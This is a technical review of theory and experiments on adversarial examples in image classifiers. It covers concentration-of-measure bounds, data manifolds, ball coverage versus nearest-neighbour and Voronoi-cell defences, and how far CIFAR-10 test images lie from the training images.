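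| | After an l_2 step of 0.25 | After an l_infinity step of 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half with mean brightness below 0.5 | 81% | All but about 10^-9 |
| Half with first value below 0.5 | 75% | 53.1% |
| Proven minimum for any half of the cube | 73% | 53.1% |

Under l_2, halves whose boundary depends on one value and halves whose boundary depends on many behave similarly, because the attacker can use the whole budget on one value or spread it over all of them. Under l_infinity, the attacker gains a great deal when the boundary depends on many values but very little when it depends on one.

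A minimum that holds for every half of the cube also holds for the half defined by the first value, so it can't be above 53.1%. Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives almost exactly that figure, so a better proof could barely raise the minimum. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, prove the corresponding result for standard Gaussian data, which is that the slowest-growing sets under $\ell_\infty$ are half-spaces defined by a single coordinate.

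The bound is stronger when there are many classes, since each then has a smaller region. If a class is spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube and a classifier gives it only that region, the bound implies that a step of 8/255 can fool the classifier on at least 23% of the class's inputs, which is still far from "most points".

The weak bound means that nobody can prove l_infinity attacks inevitable from the shape of the cube alone, but it does not make ordinary networks safe from them. A network that recognises photographs has to combine evidence from many pixels, so its boundaries are probably more like the one based on mean brightness. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the same effect, in which thousands of small changes add up.

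### When the data are not spread evenly

The l_2 bound depends heavily on U_c, which can be huge even for a class that looks well spread out. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube in which every value lies between 0 and 0.9. That cube fills 0.9^3072 of the input cube, so U_c is about 10^141. The bound is then negative, and so uninformative, until ε is near 10. Even if spread equally over all values, a change that large would shift each one by 46 brightness levels.

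Robust classification can be possible in such a case. Let class A be spread over the smaller cube and class B over the whole input cube. A typical input from class B has about 307 values above 0.9, and its l_2 distance from the smaller cube is about 1. A classifier could assign A to every point within 0.4 of the smaller cube and B to all other points. An l_2 step shorter than 0.4 could then change the label of no input from class A and of fewer than one in 100,000 inputs from class B.

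But a large U_c does not guarantee safety. If two classes share the smaller cube and mean brightness divides them, nearly every input is again close to the boundary. U_c is as large as before, so the bound for the whole cube does not show this. To show it, one would have to apply the theorem to the smaller cube.

If photographs lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, their volume is zero and U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel and then attacking the noisy image. The noise gives the manifold some thickness and makes U_c finite, but probably still too large for the bound to be useful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how small a volume real image classes occupy and found that the bound fell below zero at realistic values of ε.

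Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the problem by working on the manifold itself. They assume that a generator turns a list z of k independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and that moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times as far. All the images then lie on a surface with at most k dimensions, however many pixels they have. If no class contains more than half the images, the share of images whose label can change after a step of size η is at least

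1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

The proof applies the Gaussian result about half-spaces to z. At η = 2L the share is 83%, and the generator can still produce the altered image. If L = 1 and the images are scaled to be about as long as z, whose typical length is √k, then a step of 2L is 2% of an image's length when k = 10,000. When k = 20 it is 45%, which is too large to count as a small perturbation. The manifold hypothesis is therefore a good reply to this theorem only if the intrinsic dimension is low or the generator is far from smooth.

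Fawzi and colleagues also examine attacks that leave the surface. Suppose a classifier gives an image the same label after any change of up to size r along the surface. A new classifier can first replace its input with the nearest image on the surface, then apply the original classifier. If an attacker moves the image by less than r/2, the nearest image on the surface is also less than r/2 from the altered input, so it is less than r from the original and gets the same label. In principle, leaving the surface therefore at most halves the distance an attacker needs. But this defence requires an exact description of the surface, which nobody has for photographs.

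A calculation using a generator with k = 100 as a model of CIFAR-10 showed that, for any classifier, a quarter of the images have an adversarial example within 10% of the image's length. In practice, an adversarially trained network had errors within 0.2% of the image's length for a quarter of the images, and standard networks had them within about 0.02%. Even if the generator was a faithful model of CIFAR-10, the calculated limit was fifty times the distance measured for the adversarially trained network.

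Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to human vision. If people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with many dimensions. We can also use the cube theorem to infer from human robustness how images are distributed. Suppose people would still see a cat in nearly every cat photograph after any l_2 change of size 3. For images with 3,072 values, such a change shifts each value by about 14 brightness levels if spread equally. Because the theorem applies to people's labels too, U_c for cats must be more than 10^13. The more robust people are, the less evenly spread the images must be, and the less we can learn about machines from the theorem.

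### Measuring concentration on real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the assumption on image datasets. They looked for a set that contains at least a given share of the images and expands as little as possible. Suppose a set with 5% of the images expands to only 18%. A classifier that was wrong exactly on this set would have an error within reach of 18% of the images, so concentration of measure can't explain why another classifier with the same error rate fails on 50%. The search covers only sets of certain shapes, and a better search could lower the 18% but not raise it.

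For l_infinity changes, an earlier method grouped the most tightly clustered images, drew a box around each group and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. Prescott and colleagues later used half-spaces instead. They tested both methods on artificial Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, where a half-space containing half the data should expand to cover 84.13% of it after a step of one standard deviation. The smallest expansion found with half-spaces covered 84.18%, and the smallest found with boxes covered 100%.

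The table compares the sets each group found with the networks Mądry and colleagues trained. Each cell gives the error rate without an attack, then the error rate under attack.

| Dataset and radius | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Half-spaces (Prescott and colleagues) | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.25% → 1.75% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 5.22% → 6.28% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

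The half-space results overturned Mahloujifar and colleagues' conclusion, based on boxes, that the MNIST network was close to the best possible. On CIFAR-10 the starting error rates differ, so the increase under attack is more informative than the final rate. The half-space's error rate rose by about one percentage point and the trained network's by 40. Mahloujifar and colleagues' boxes started from a similar error rate of 5.94% and reached 18.13% under attack, which suggests that much of what they had measured came from their choice of shape.

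Photographs do not concentrate in this way because their pixels vary together. In uniform noise, bright and dark values cancel out, so mean brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.005, and a step of 8/255 is six times that. Mean brightness varies more among photographs because some are dark all over and others are bright all over. If it had a standard deviation of 0.12 in a collection and followed a bell curve, the same step would expand the darkest 5% to only about 8% of the collection, whereas in uniform noise it would expand the darkest 5% to all but about one image in 100,000.

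Gilmer and colleagues had already seen this on MNIST under l_2. They found a half-space that contained 1% of the images and whose average distance from an image was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. For Mądry and colleagues' network it was about 5.0, despite a higher error rate of 1.4%. Adversarial training had pushed errors further away without reducing their number. On the spheres, a network already close to the limit could not have improved in this way.

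Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, identified a weakness in these measurements. The search ignores labels, so the sets it finds may lie where no sensible classifier would make errors. If the data form two round clouds of points, one for each class, the slowest-growing set is at the end of one cloud farthest from the other, where the points are easiest to classify. Real classifiers tend to make their errors between the clouds, where an error set expands into much denser data.

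To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and Evans used labels that many people had given to each CIFAR-10 test image. They scored each image from 0, if everyone agreed with the official label, to 2, if everyone agreed on a different one. The average score was below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust models got wrong. They then searched only for error sets with an average score of at least 0.17.

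For a classifier with 8% errors on unaltered images and l_infinity changes of 8/255, accounting for the way errors cluster on ambiguous images lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best model at the time reached 66%. Of the 34 percentage points it lost, 8 were ordinary errors, 2 could be due to concentration without regard to labels, and 8 more could be due to the clustering of errors on ambiguous images. These factors don't explain the remaining 16 points, almost half the total. The unexplained gap may be larger, because a better search might raise the 82% limit, just as searching over half-spaces improved on searching over boxes. Zhang and Evans also warn that such a limit doesn't guarantee that any training method can find a classifier that reaches it.

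### Answering "don't know"

Shafahi and colleagues assume that a classifier must assign a class to every point in the cube. If it could also answer "don't know", it could label only small regions around the data and refuse everything in between, so that no small perturbation would move an input from one class to another. But the cube theorem still applies, with "don't know" as an additional label. An attacker could therefore still push inputs into the refusal region, where the classifier would give no answer instead of a wrong one.

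When data is spread evenly, a classifier has to reject nearly all inputs to prevent small perturbations from switching one label to another. An example is a classifier that separates bright from dark in the earlier noise images with 3,072 values. To stop an l_infinity step of 8/255 from turning "bright" into "dark", it has to answer "don't know" for all images whose mean brightness is within 4/255 of 0.5. That range covers three standard deviations on either side of 0.5, so it includes 99.7% of images.

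On real photographs, a classifier can refuse far fewer inputs, but the gain so far is also small. Zhang and Evans let an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network skip the 2% of test images that people found most ambiguous. Its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the maximum of 60.7% possible from skipping 2%. However, they used people's labels to choose which images to skip, and a classifier in use would have to recognise them by itself.

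The harm from a refusal depends on what happens next. A phone that doesn't recognise a face can fall back on a passcode, and its owner loses a few seconds. If a self-driving car's classifier returns "don't know" for a stop sign, the attack may already have succeeded.

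## Samples on a flat sheet: how much of its surroundings the training balls cover

Evenly spread data are a poor model of photographs, which can vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. This fact is also the best reply to the volume count. If photographs lie on a k-dimensional sheet inside the input cube, a defence only has to cover the sheet with balls, not fill the whole cube. The number of balls needed then depends on k, not on the number of pixels.

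Khoury and Hadfield-Menell place training examples in a regular grid on a flat k-dimensional sheet. The points farthest from any example are the centres of the grid's cells, at a distance of √k/2 times the spacing, so l_2 balls of radius ε cover the sheet if the spacing is at most 2ε/√k. Suppose the sheet has sides of length 1 and ε is 0.5, the l_2 radius that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. Three examples along each axis are then enough for a five-dimensional sheet, or 243 in total, and five along each axis are enough for a 20-dimensional sheet, or about 10^14. These numbers are the same whether the images have 30 values or 150,528. Filling the cube with such balls would take at least 10^4390 of them for images of CIFAR-10's size.

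Twenty is a plausible value of k. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) used three methods to estimate the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10, with results between 9 and 32. Nobody has 10^14 training images, but that is far fewer than filling the cube would take, and the number does not grow with d.

### The attacker steps off the sheet

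The argument leaves out the attacker, who can also move in the d − k directions that lead off the sheet. A defence that relies on balls therefore has to cover the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ask how much of the tube the training balls cover when ball and tube have the same radius ε, which is the case when researchers train and test a defence at one radius.

Write V_n for the volume of an l_2 ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, so that a ball of radius ε has the volume V_n·ε^n. Let |X| be the number of training examples, and vol_k(M) the size of the sheet measured in its own k dimensions (a length for a wire, an area for a surface). The balls have a total volume of at most

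|X| · V_d · ε^d,

with equality if none of them overlap. Above each point of the sheet, the tube contains a ball of radius ε in the d − k directions leading off it, so the tube has a volume of at least

vol_k(M) · V_(d−k) · ε^(d−k).

Dividing the first expression by the second leaves ε^k, and the formula for V_n from the volume count turns V_d/V_(d−k) into π^(k/2)·Γ((d−k)/2 + 1)/Γ(d/2 + 1). The ratio of the two Γ's is at most (2/(d−k))^(k/2). The covered share of the tube is therefore at most

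(2π/(d−k))^(k/2) · ε^k·|X| / vol_k(M).

For a wire in a room, with k = 1 and d = 3, the exact ratio is 4/3 times the radius times the number of examples per unit of length. Balls with a radius of one centimetre, placed every ten centimetres, give 13%, as in the earlier example. For a curved manifold, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also require ε to be small enough that the tube doesn't overlap itself.

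With the number of examples fixed, this bound on coverage of the tube goes to zero as d grows, but only as a power of d, not exponentially. For k = 20, doubling the number of pixels divides the bound by about a thousand. Coverage of the input cube does shrink exponentially. Doubling d squares the share that one l_infinity ball covers, which on CIFAR-10 takes it from 10^-3694 to 10^-7388.

The bound can be very small even when the balls cover the whole sheet. Suppose k = 20, d = 3,072 and the examples lie on the widest grid whose balls cover the sheet. The grid spacing is then 2ε/√20, so ε^k·|X|/vol_k(M) equals (√20/2)^20 = 5^10, or about 10^7. The factor (2π/3,052)^10 is about 10^-27. Multiplying the two shows that the balls fill at most about 10^-20 of the sheet's tube, whatever the radius or the size of the sheet.

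### Why the balls miss the tube

Nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge. With d − k = 3,052 directions leading off the sheet, all but a fraction of about 5 × 10^-14 of the volume is more than 0.99ε from the sheet. At a height h above the sheet, a ball centred on the sheet extends sideways by √(ε² − h²). At a typical height, this is about ε·√(2/(d − k)), or 2.6% of the radius.

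A ball that covers a 20-dimensional patch of radius ε on the sheet therefore covers a patch of radius 0.026ε at the height where most of the tube lies. Raising 0.026 to the 20th power gives about 10^-32, so even with the factor of 10^7 in the grid's favour, the covered share at a typical height is only about 10^-26. The average is higher, at 10^-20, because a small minority of points lie closer to the sheet, where the balls are wider.

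The same volumes give a lower limit on the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the whole tube, wherever their centres are. For k = 20 and d = 3,072, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula gives nearly 10^20 times as many balls as the grid that covers the sheet.

### A slightly larger ball covers everything

These numbers depend on the ball and the tube having the same radius. Suppose the balls of radius ε cover a flat sheet. Any point in the sheet's tube is at most ε from the sheet, and the nearest point on the sheet is at most ε from a training example. By Pythagoras, the point in the tube is at most √2·ε from that example. The grid that covers 10^-20 of the tube with balls of radius 0.5 therefore covers all of the same tube with balls of radius 0.71. For curved sheets and other norms, the triangle inequality guarantees that balls of radius 2ε cover the tube.

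By contrast, no finite number of balls of radius ε centred on the sheet would be enough, because a point at the full height ε is covered only by a ball centred directly below it. The 10^-20 therefore comes from matching the radii at least as much as from high codimension. A designer who wants safety at 0.5 could in principle train at 0.71, provided the classes are far enough apart that balls of that size around different classes don't overlap.

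The remedy assumes that the examples cover the sheet, but at k = 20 they don't. A grid with two examples along each of 20 axes needs about a million examples, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. For real datasets, the exponential growth in k is the harder problem to fix.

Under l_infinity, even the larger radius can be unnecessary. Suppose the sheet is parallel to the axes of the cube, so that k pixel values vary and the others stay fixed. An l_infinity ball is a cube with sides parallel to the axes, so it extends the full ε along the sheet at every height above it, up to ε. Balls that cover the sheet therefore also cover its whole tube. A 20-dimensional sheet that spans the full width of the input cube needs 16 balls of radius 8/255 along each axis, or 16^20 (about 10^24) in total, while the input cube needs about 10^3699.

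Real images don't vary in only a few fixed pixels, however, and the difficulty returns when the sheet is tilted. Brightening a picture by adding the same amount to every value moves it along a line that runs diagonally through the cube. Balls of radius ε placed side by side along this line cover all of it but only 1/d of its tube, or 0.03% for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values. A typical point in the tube has some values almost ε above those of the nearest picture on the line and others almost ε below, so a ball centred slightly farther along the line misses it.

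### One boundary for two norms

The norm also affects where the best boundary between two classes runs. For the earlier spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary under l_2 is the sphere halfway between them, which is 0.15 from every input. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare it with the set of points that are equally far from both spheres under l_infinity. To find one such point, they rest a small cube on the top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then on the l_infinity boundary.

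If the cube has sides of length 2Δ, one of those corners is at (Δ, Δ, …, Δ, 1 + 2Δ). Setting its distance from the origin to 1.3 gives Δ = 0.033. Δ shrinks like 1/√d because every extra coordinate pushes the corners farther out. An l_2 attacker who starts at the top of the inner sphere therefore crosses the l_infinity boundary after moving 0.033, less than a quarter of the 0.15 needed to reach the halfway sphere.

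This example doesn't prove Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, though the conclusion may well be true in general. They measure a boundary's robustness by its shortest distance from any input, and on that measure the halfway sphere is optimal under l_infinity too. Its l_infinity distance is 0.15/√500, or 0.0067. No boundary can do better, because changing each coordinate by 0.0134 is enough to move an input whose coordinates are all equal from one sphere to the other. The example does prove that aiming for the l_infinity boundary can greatly reduce l_2 robustness, even when some boundary is optimal in both norms.

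Measurements on MNIST fit this weaker claim. One model by Schott and colleagues kept 80% accuracy under l_2 attacks but 8% under l_infinity attacks, and a variant kept 77% under l_infinity attacks and 39% under l_2 attacks. Schott and colleagues described Mądry and colleagues' classifier, which is also weak under l_2 attacks, as overfitted to the l_infinity norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the classifier did exactly what it was trained to do.

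### How nearest neighbours get by with fewer examples

The nearest-neighbour classifier instead divides the space into Voronoi cells, one around each training example. A cell contains every point closer to its example than to any other, and all of those points get the example's label. When an attacker moves an input perpendicularly off a flat sheet, its squared distances to all the examples on the sheet grow by the same amount, so the nearest of them stays the nearest. The cells therefore extend off the sheet like columns, and where they extend towards another class, they end about halfway to it.

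Khoury and Hadfield-Menell turn this into a theorem. Let r be half the smallest distance between two classes, and suppose every point of the manifold is within δ of a training example of its own class. A point in the tube of radius ε is then at most ε + δ from an example of the right class and at least 2r − ε from anything in another class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right throughout the tube if

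δ ≤ 2(r − ε).

They compare it with an idealised form of adversarial training, a learner that is right everywhere within r of each training example, which is the largest radius at which balls of different classes can't overlap. For every point of the tube to be inside some ball, ε + δ has to be at most r, so this learner needs

δ ≤ r − ε.

It needs examples twice as close together, and in k dimensions that can mean 2^k times as many.

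These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. To show that the gap is real, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work out a case exactly, with two parallel flat sheets a distance of 2 apart, so that r = 1. By Pythagoras, a point in the tube is at most √(ε² + δ²) from an example on its own sheet. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs this to be at most 2 − ε, which gives δ ≤ 2√(1−ε). The ball-based learner needs it to be at most 1, which gives δ ≤ √(1−ε²). The number of examples it takes to cover a flat sheet is proportional to 1/δ^k, so the ball-based learner needs about

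(2/√(1+ε))^k

times as many, which is always more than 2^(k/2). For k = 20 and ε = 0.5, that is about 18,000 times as many, and for very small ε it approaches a million. The count of examples is exact only up to a constant factor, and a follow-up paper by the same pair states the ratio in that weaker form.

The ambient dimension d appears in none of these conditions. Given balls of radius r and a smaller tube to defend, the number of examples the ball-based learner needs grows exponentially with k, but it needs no more in 3,072 dimensions than in 30. The theorem therefore shows that balls are inefficient when k is large, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell present it as showing that they are inefficient in high codimension.

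### Circles and planes

To isolate the effect of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell put simple shapes into spaces with more and more dimensions. One dataset was two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3 and 1,000 training points on each. Ordinary networks with 100 hidden units became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose, while a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all the altered points correctly.

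They also found that most attack directions were nearly perpendicular to the circles, which they take as support for their account. But a random direction in a high-dimensional space is also nearly perpendicular to any given line, so the right-hand column below gives, as a baseline, the share of random directions that would pass the same test.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
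| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks clearly point away from the circle. At a codimension of 500, they are slightly less perpendicular to it than random directions would be, so their angles are not evidence that attacks tend to leave the circle.

The other dataset, which tests adversarial training, has two parallel planes, 2 apart and 20 on a side, with 450 training examples on a grid just fine enough for balls of radius 1 to cover both planes. The test points are the centres of the grid's cells, exactly 1 from the nearest examples, so any step from a test point straight off the plane leaves every training ball. For k = 2 and this grid, the bound on coverage simplifies to π/d, which is 26% of the tube at a codimension of 10 and 0.6% at 500.

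*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) scored networks on this dataset by their accuracy under attack, averaged over all attack sizes up to a maximum. Mądry and colleagues' method scored 0.94 at a codimension of 10 and 0.87 at 500. Robustness fell, as predicted, but much less than coverage, which fell by a factor of about 40. Most of the attacks failed even though they ended outside every ball.

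A version with 6,498 examples is harder to reconcile with the theory. Every point on the planes is within 0.25 of an example, so balls of radius 1 contain the whole tube out to a radius of √(1 − 0.25²), or about 0.97. If the errors came from gaps in the balls' coverage, nearly all of them should have disappeared. But in high codimension the additional examples improved robustness only a little, and a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the original 450 was still better. At smaller attack sizes, the remaining errors were inside the training balls, where adversarial training is supposed to remove them.

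An appendix to the 2018 paper suggests that the training went wrong partly by making its own attack less able to find errors. In a two-dimensional version of the task, the trained network's loss was almost flat around the planes. The attack used in training takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it made little progress and drifted sideways. Two attacks that ignore the size of the gradient went straight to the boundary and found more errors. This failure is different from leaving the tube uncovered.

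### Nearest neighbours on real images

On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with Mądry and colleagues' network, using l_infinity attacks aimed at the network. The two did about equally well up to a radius of 0.3, the radius used in training. At 0.5, the network's accuracy was zero, while the nearest-neighbour classifier got 78% of the same altered images right.

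That comparison favours nearest neighbours, since the attacks weren't designed for them. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains why such attacks fail. A network's weak points are often pixels that are dark in nearly every training image of both classes. Brightening one of these pixels moves the image away from both classes, so its nearest neighbour may not change. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also wrote an attack for nearest neighbours, which fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the network. However, many of the resulting images had started to look like the wrong digit, and people would probably have made some of the same mistakes.

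For nearest-neighbour classifiers, one can calculate the smallest change that causes an error without running an attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) take each training image of a wrong class and find the shortest step that brings the test image closer to it than to every image of the right class. Comparing two squared distances gives a condition that is linear in the step, so each search is a standard convex problem with an exact solution. The shortest of these steps is the smallest change that causes an error. Earlier attacks wrongly assumed that this step would point straight at some training image, and the steps they found could be longer than the shortest one by any factor.

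For nearest neighbours on MNIST, the smallest l_2 change averaged 1.49, close to the earlier 1.3 for an ordinary network and far below the 5.0 for Mądry and colleagues' network. The network figures are only upper limits, because a better attack might find closer errors, so the true gap between nearest neighbours and the robust network may be smaller than it appears. Still, nearest neighbours don't seem to have the large advantage on MNIST that the first comparison suggested, although Wang and colleagues report a lower robust error for them than for a convolutional network.

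The most favourable results come from Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*. They prove that if a test image is closer by δ to the nearest training image of the right class than to the nearest one of a wrong class, no l_2 change smaller than δ/2 can alter the label the nearest-neighbour classifier gives it. They then tested the classifier on 135 two-class tasks, one for each pair of classes within MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures). Averaged over several attacks, it had higher robust accuracy than TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training, and it took about a twenty-thousandth of the time to set up.

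Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 defences from RobustBench and found that nearest neighbours beat almost all of them when the attack differed "only slightly" from the one used in training. Their main example changes the attack more than that, though. It replaces the l_infinity ball of radius 8/255 with the smallest l_2 ball that contains it, which has a radius of 1.74. This is more than three times the usual 0.5, and it lets an attacker change a single value from 0 to 1. One leading model's accuracy fell below 5% under this attack. The result supports the point about norms better than it supports a general verdict on adversarial training. Comparing raw pixels is also a poor way to recognise photographs when there are more than two classes, so few people would use nearest neighbours in place of a network.

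### Training inside Voronoi cells

In their follow-up, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell try to combine the two. They keep the network and the two nested optimization problems of adversarial training, but let the attacker move anywhere in a training example's Voronoi cell instead of in a ball. Together the cells fill the whole space, so they cover the whole tube. The cells are larger where other classes are farther away, so nobody has to choose a radius.

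Under l_2, a program can keep the attacker inside a cell by moving it back to the nearest point of the cell after each step, which is again a convex problem. For other norms, the cells can have awkward shapes, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a simpler method, in which the attacker takes steps that raise the loss and stops when the next one would leave the cell. To save time, the program checks only the ten nearest examples in each of the other classes. It ignores examples of the same class because the network should give points in their cells the same label.

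| Dataset | Training in balls | Training in Voronoi cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planes, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Planes, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The scores are again accuracies averaged over attack sizes. The gain on MNIST comes almost entirely from radii above 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues' network was not trained on. At radius 0.4, that network's accuracy was 2.6%, compared with 76.3% for the new one. Retraining with the old method in balls of radius 0.4 raised its score to 0.76, so a larger ball recovered most of the difference. The retrained network was worse at small radii, however.

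There are two reasons for caution about the 76.3%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two fairly simple attacks, and stronger ones might have lowered it. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that many balls of radius 0.4 contain pictures of other digits. Voronoi cells have the same problem, because a cell ends halfway to the next example of another class, which may not be where people would draw the line between the classes.

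On CIFAR-10 the two methods tied. Using the cells improved accuracy under larger changes but reduced it on unaltered images. If low coverage of the tube were the main reason ball-trained networks fail on photographs, letting the attacker use the whole tube should have helped more. However, 50,000 images may be too few for the cells to follow the sheet, or the shortcut may explore too little of each cell.

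Voronoi cells can also be used to measure robustness. In *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020) restrict the attacker to the part of each ball inside the example's cell. These regions don't overlap even when the balls are large, so a classifier doesn't have to get one example wrong to be robust around another. As the radius grows, the nearest-neighbour classifier becomes the only one with a perfect score on this measure for the training data, apart from ties on the borders between cells. For balls with a radius smaller than half the distance between the closest two examples, the new measure is the same as the usual one. A defence that fully succeeds in such balls therefore agrees with the nearest-neighbour classifier inside them. Kim and colleagues don't examine how well any of this carries over to new images.

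### What a learner does outside its balls

The ball-based learner needs more examples than nearest neighbours only because of the assumption that it may behave arbitrarily outside its balls. If it gave each point outside the balls the label of the nearest ball, it would need no more examples than nearest neighbours do.

For networks with ordinary training, the assumption is almost literally true in one setting. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer whose training inputs all lie on a flat sheet through the origin. Each training step adds multiples of training inputs to a hidden unit's weights, and those inputs have no component off the sheet. The part of the weights that responds to off-sheet changes therefore keeps its random initial values, which have no effect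 on the network's output for any training input.

Melamed and colleagues prove that an attacker can exploit these leftover weights. When the codimension is much larger than the number of hidden units, moving any given input along a single off-sheet direction, or its opposite, will with high probability flip the input's label. The step needed is small compared with the input's length, at least for inputs that the network classifies with the smallest margin. Starting with smaller random weights helps, and so does weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, including those that the data don't affect. In experiments with three-layer networks, smaller starting weights moved off-sheet errors much farther away but made almost no difference to attacks that stayed on the sheet.

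Haldar and colleagues object that this weakness comes from stopping training early, and that the leftover weights no longer matter if training runs to convergence. They analyse data that form several clusters, each with its own small random offset in all d dimensions. A network can use these meaningless offsets to tell the clusters apart, so its behaviour off the sheet depends on chance features of the training data rather than on the starting weights. For networks trained to convergence, the size of the attack needed falls as the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows, and under l_infinity it goes to zero.

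Salvatore and colleagues point out that high codimension can't explain every adversarial example, because some, like those on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, lie on the data manifold itself. The results on leftover weights are about ordinary training, whereas adversarial training feeds the network inputs off the sheet and so corrects the weights that respond to off-sheet changes. Because the network uses the same weights inside and outside the balls, a correction at one point of the tube can also change the label of points that no ball contains.

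## CIFAR-10 test images: robustness outside the training balls

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images that are held out of training. If adversarial training protected only the points inside the balls around the training images, and the test images lay far from all the training images, an attack should succeed on almost every test image.

### How far apart the images are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the l_infinity distance from each test image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.220 and the average 0.479, while the usual attack radius is 8/255, or 0.031. They then gave every image a random label and measured again. Nine in ten pairs of images had different labels, so the second measurement approximates the distance to the nearest training image of any class. The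 smallest distance was 0.098 and the average 0.475.

A test ball and a training ball overlap only if the two images differ by at most 16/255, or 0.063, in every value. The closest pair measured was further apart than that, so probably no test ball touches a training ball, although a closer pair could exist if both images drew the same random label. A typical test image is 15 radii away from the nearest training image. Yang and colleagues also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, which the measurements leave out, and some test images may be closer to one of those.

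The l_infinity distance is a crude measure because it depends only on the single value that differs most. For that reason, *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) uses l_2 to measure the distance between classes. In Yang and colleagues' averages, the nearest training image of any class is only about 0.004 closer in l_infinity than the nearest one of a different class, so closeness in this norm is very weak evidence of what an image shows.

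### A robust classifier exists for these images

Any two training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are separated like this, a robust and accurate classifier exists. It works like the nearest-neighbour classifier but compares the input with every possible image of each class, not just the training images. The label it gives an unaltered image stays the same under any change smaller than 0.106, which is half the gap between the classes and more than three times the usual radius.

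However, this classifier needs the test images in advance. With the training images alone, it can guarantee a label at radius 8/255 only if the right class is at least 0.063 closer to the image than any other class. On average, the right class can be only about 0.004 closer.

Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the test images as well as the training images, to see whether it could match the accuracy that the theorem shows is possible. It classified 99.99% of the attacked test images correctly, compared with 41.75% for the same training method without the test images. Networks can therefore represent a classifier that resists this attack on nearly all of these images, but learning from the training images alone doesn't produce one.

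### Accuracy on images the network has not seen

Yang and colleagues ran adversarial training on four datasets. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. Each distance in the table is the average from the random-label measurement divided by the attack radius.

| Dataset | Radius | Nearest training image, in radii | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on attacked test images |
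| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (larger network) | 0.1 | 9 | 99.95% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 9 | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 15 | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 97 | 90.5% | 82.3% |

With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network classified none of the attacked test images correctly. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on these images to 43.5%, so training in 50,000 balls made the network resist this attack in about 4,350 others. Almost certainly, none of those touched a training ball. The assumption that a network behaves arbitrarily outside its training balls is therefore false for these networks. But the network is much less reliable outside them, since its accuracy under attack is 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

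The distance to the nearest ball does not explain the size of that drop. On Restricted ImageNet, a typical test image is almost a hundred radii from the nearest training image, yet the drop is only 8 points. The comparison with CIFAR-10 is not entirely fair, because a small radius makes the task easier and also increases the distance in radii, and Restricted ImageNet has five times as many training images. Still, MNIST and SVHN have nearly the same distance in radii and very different results.

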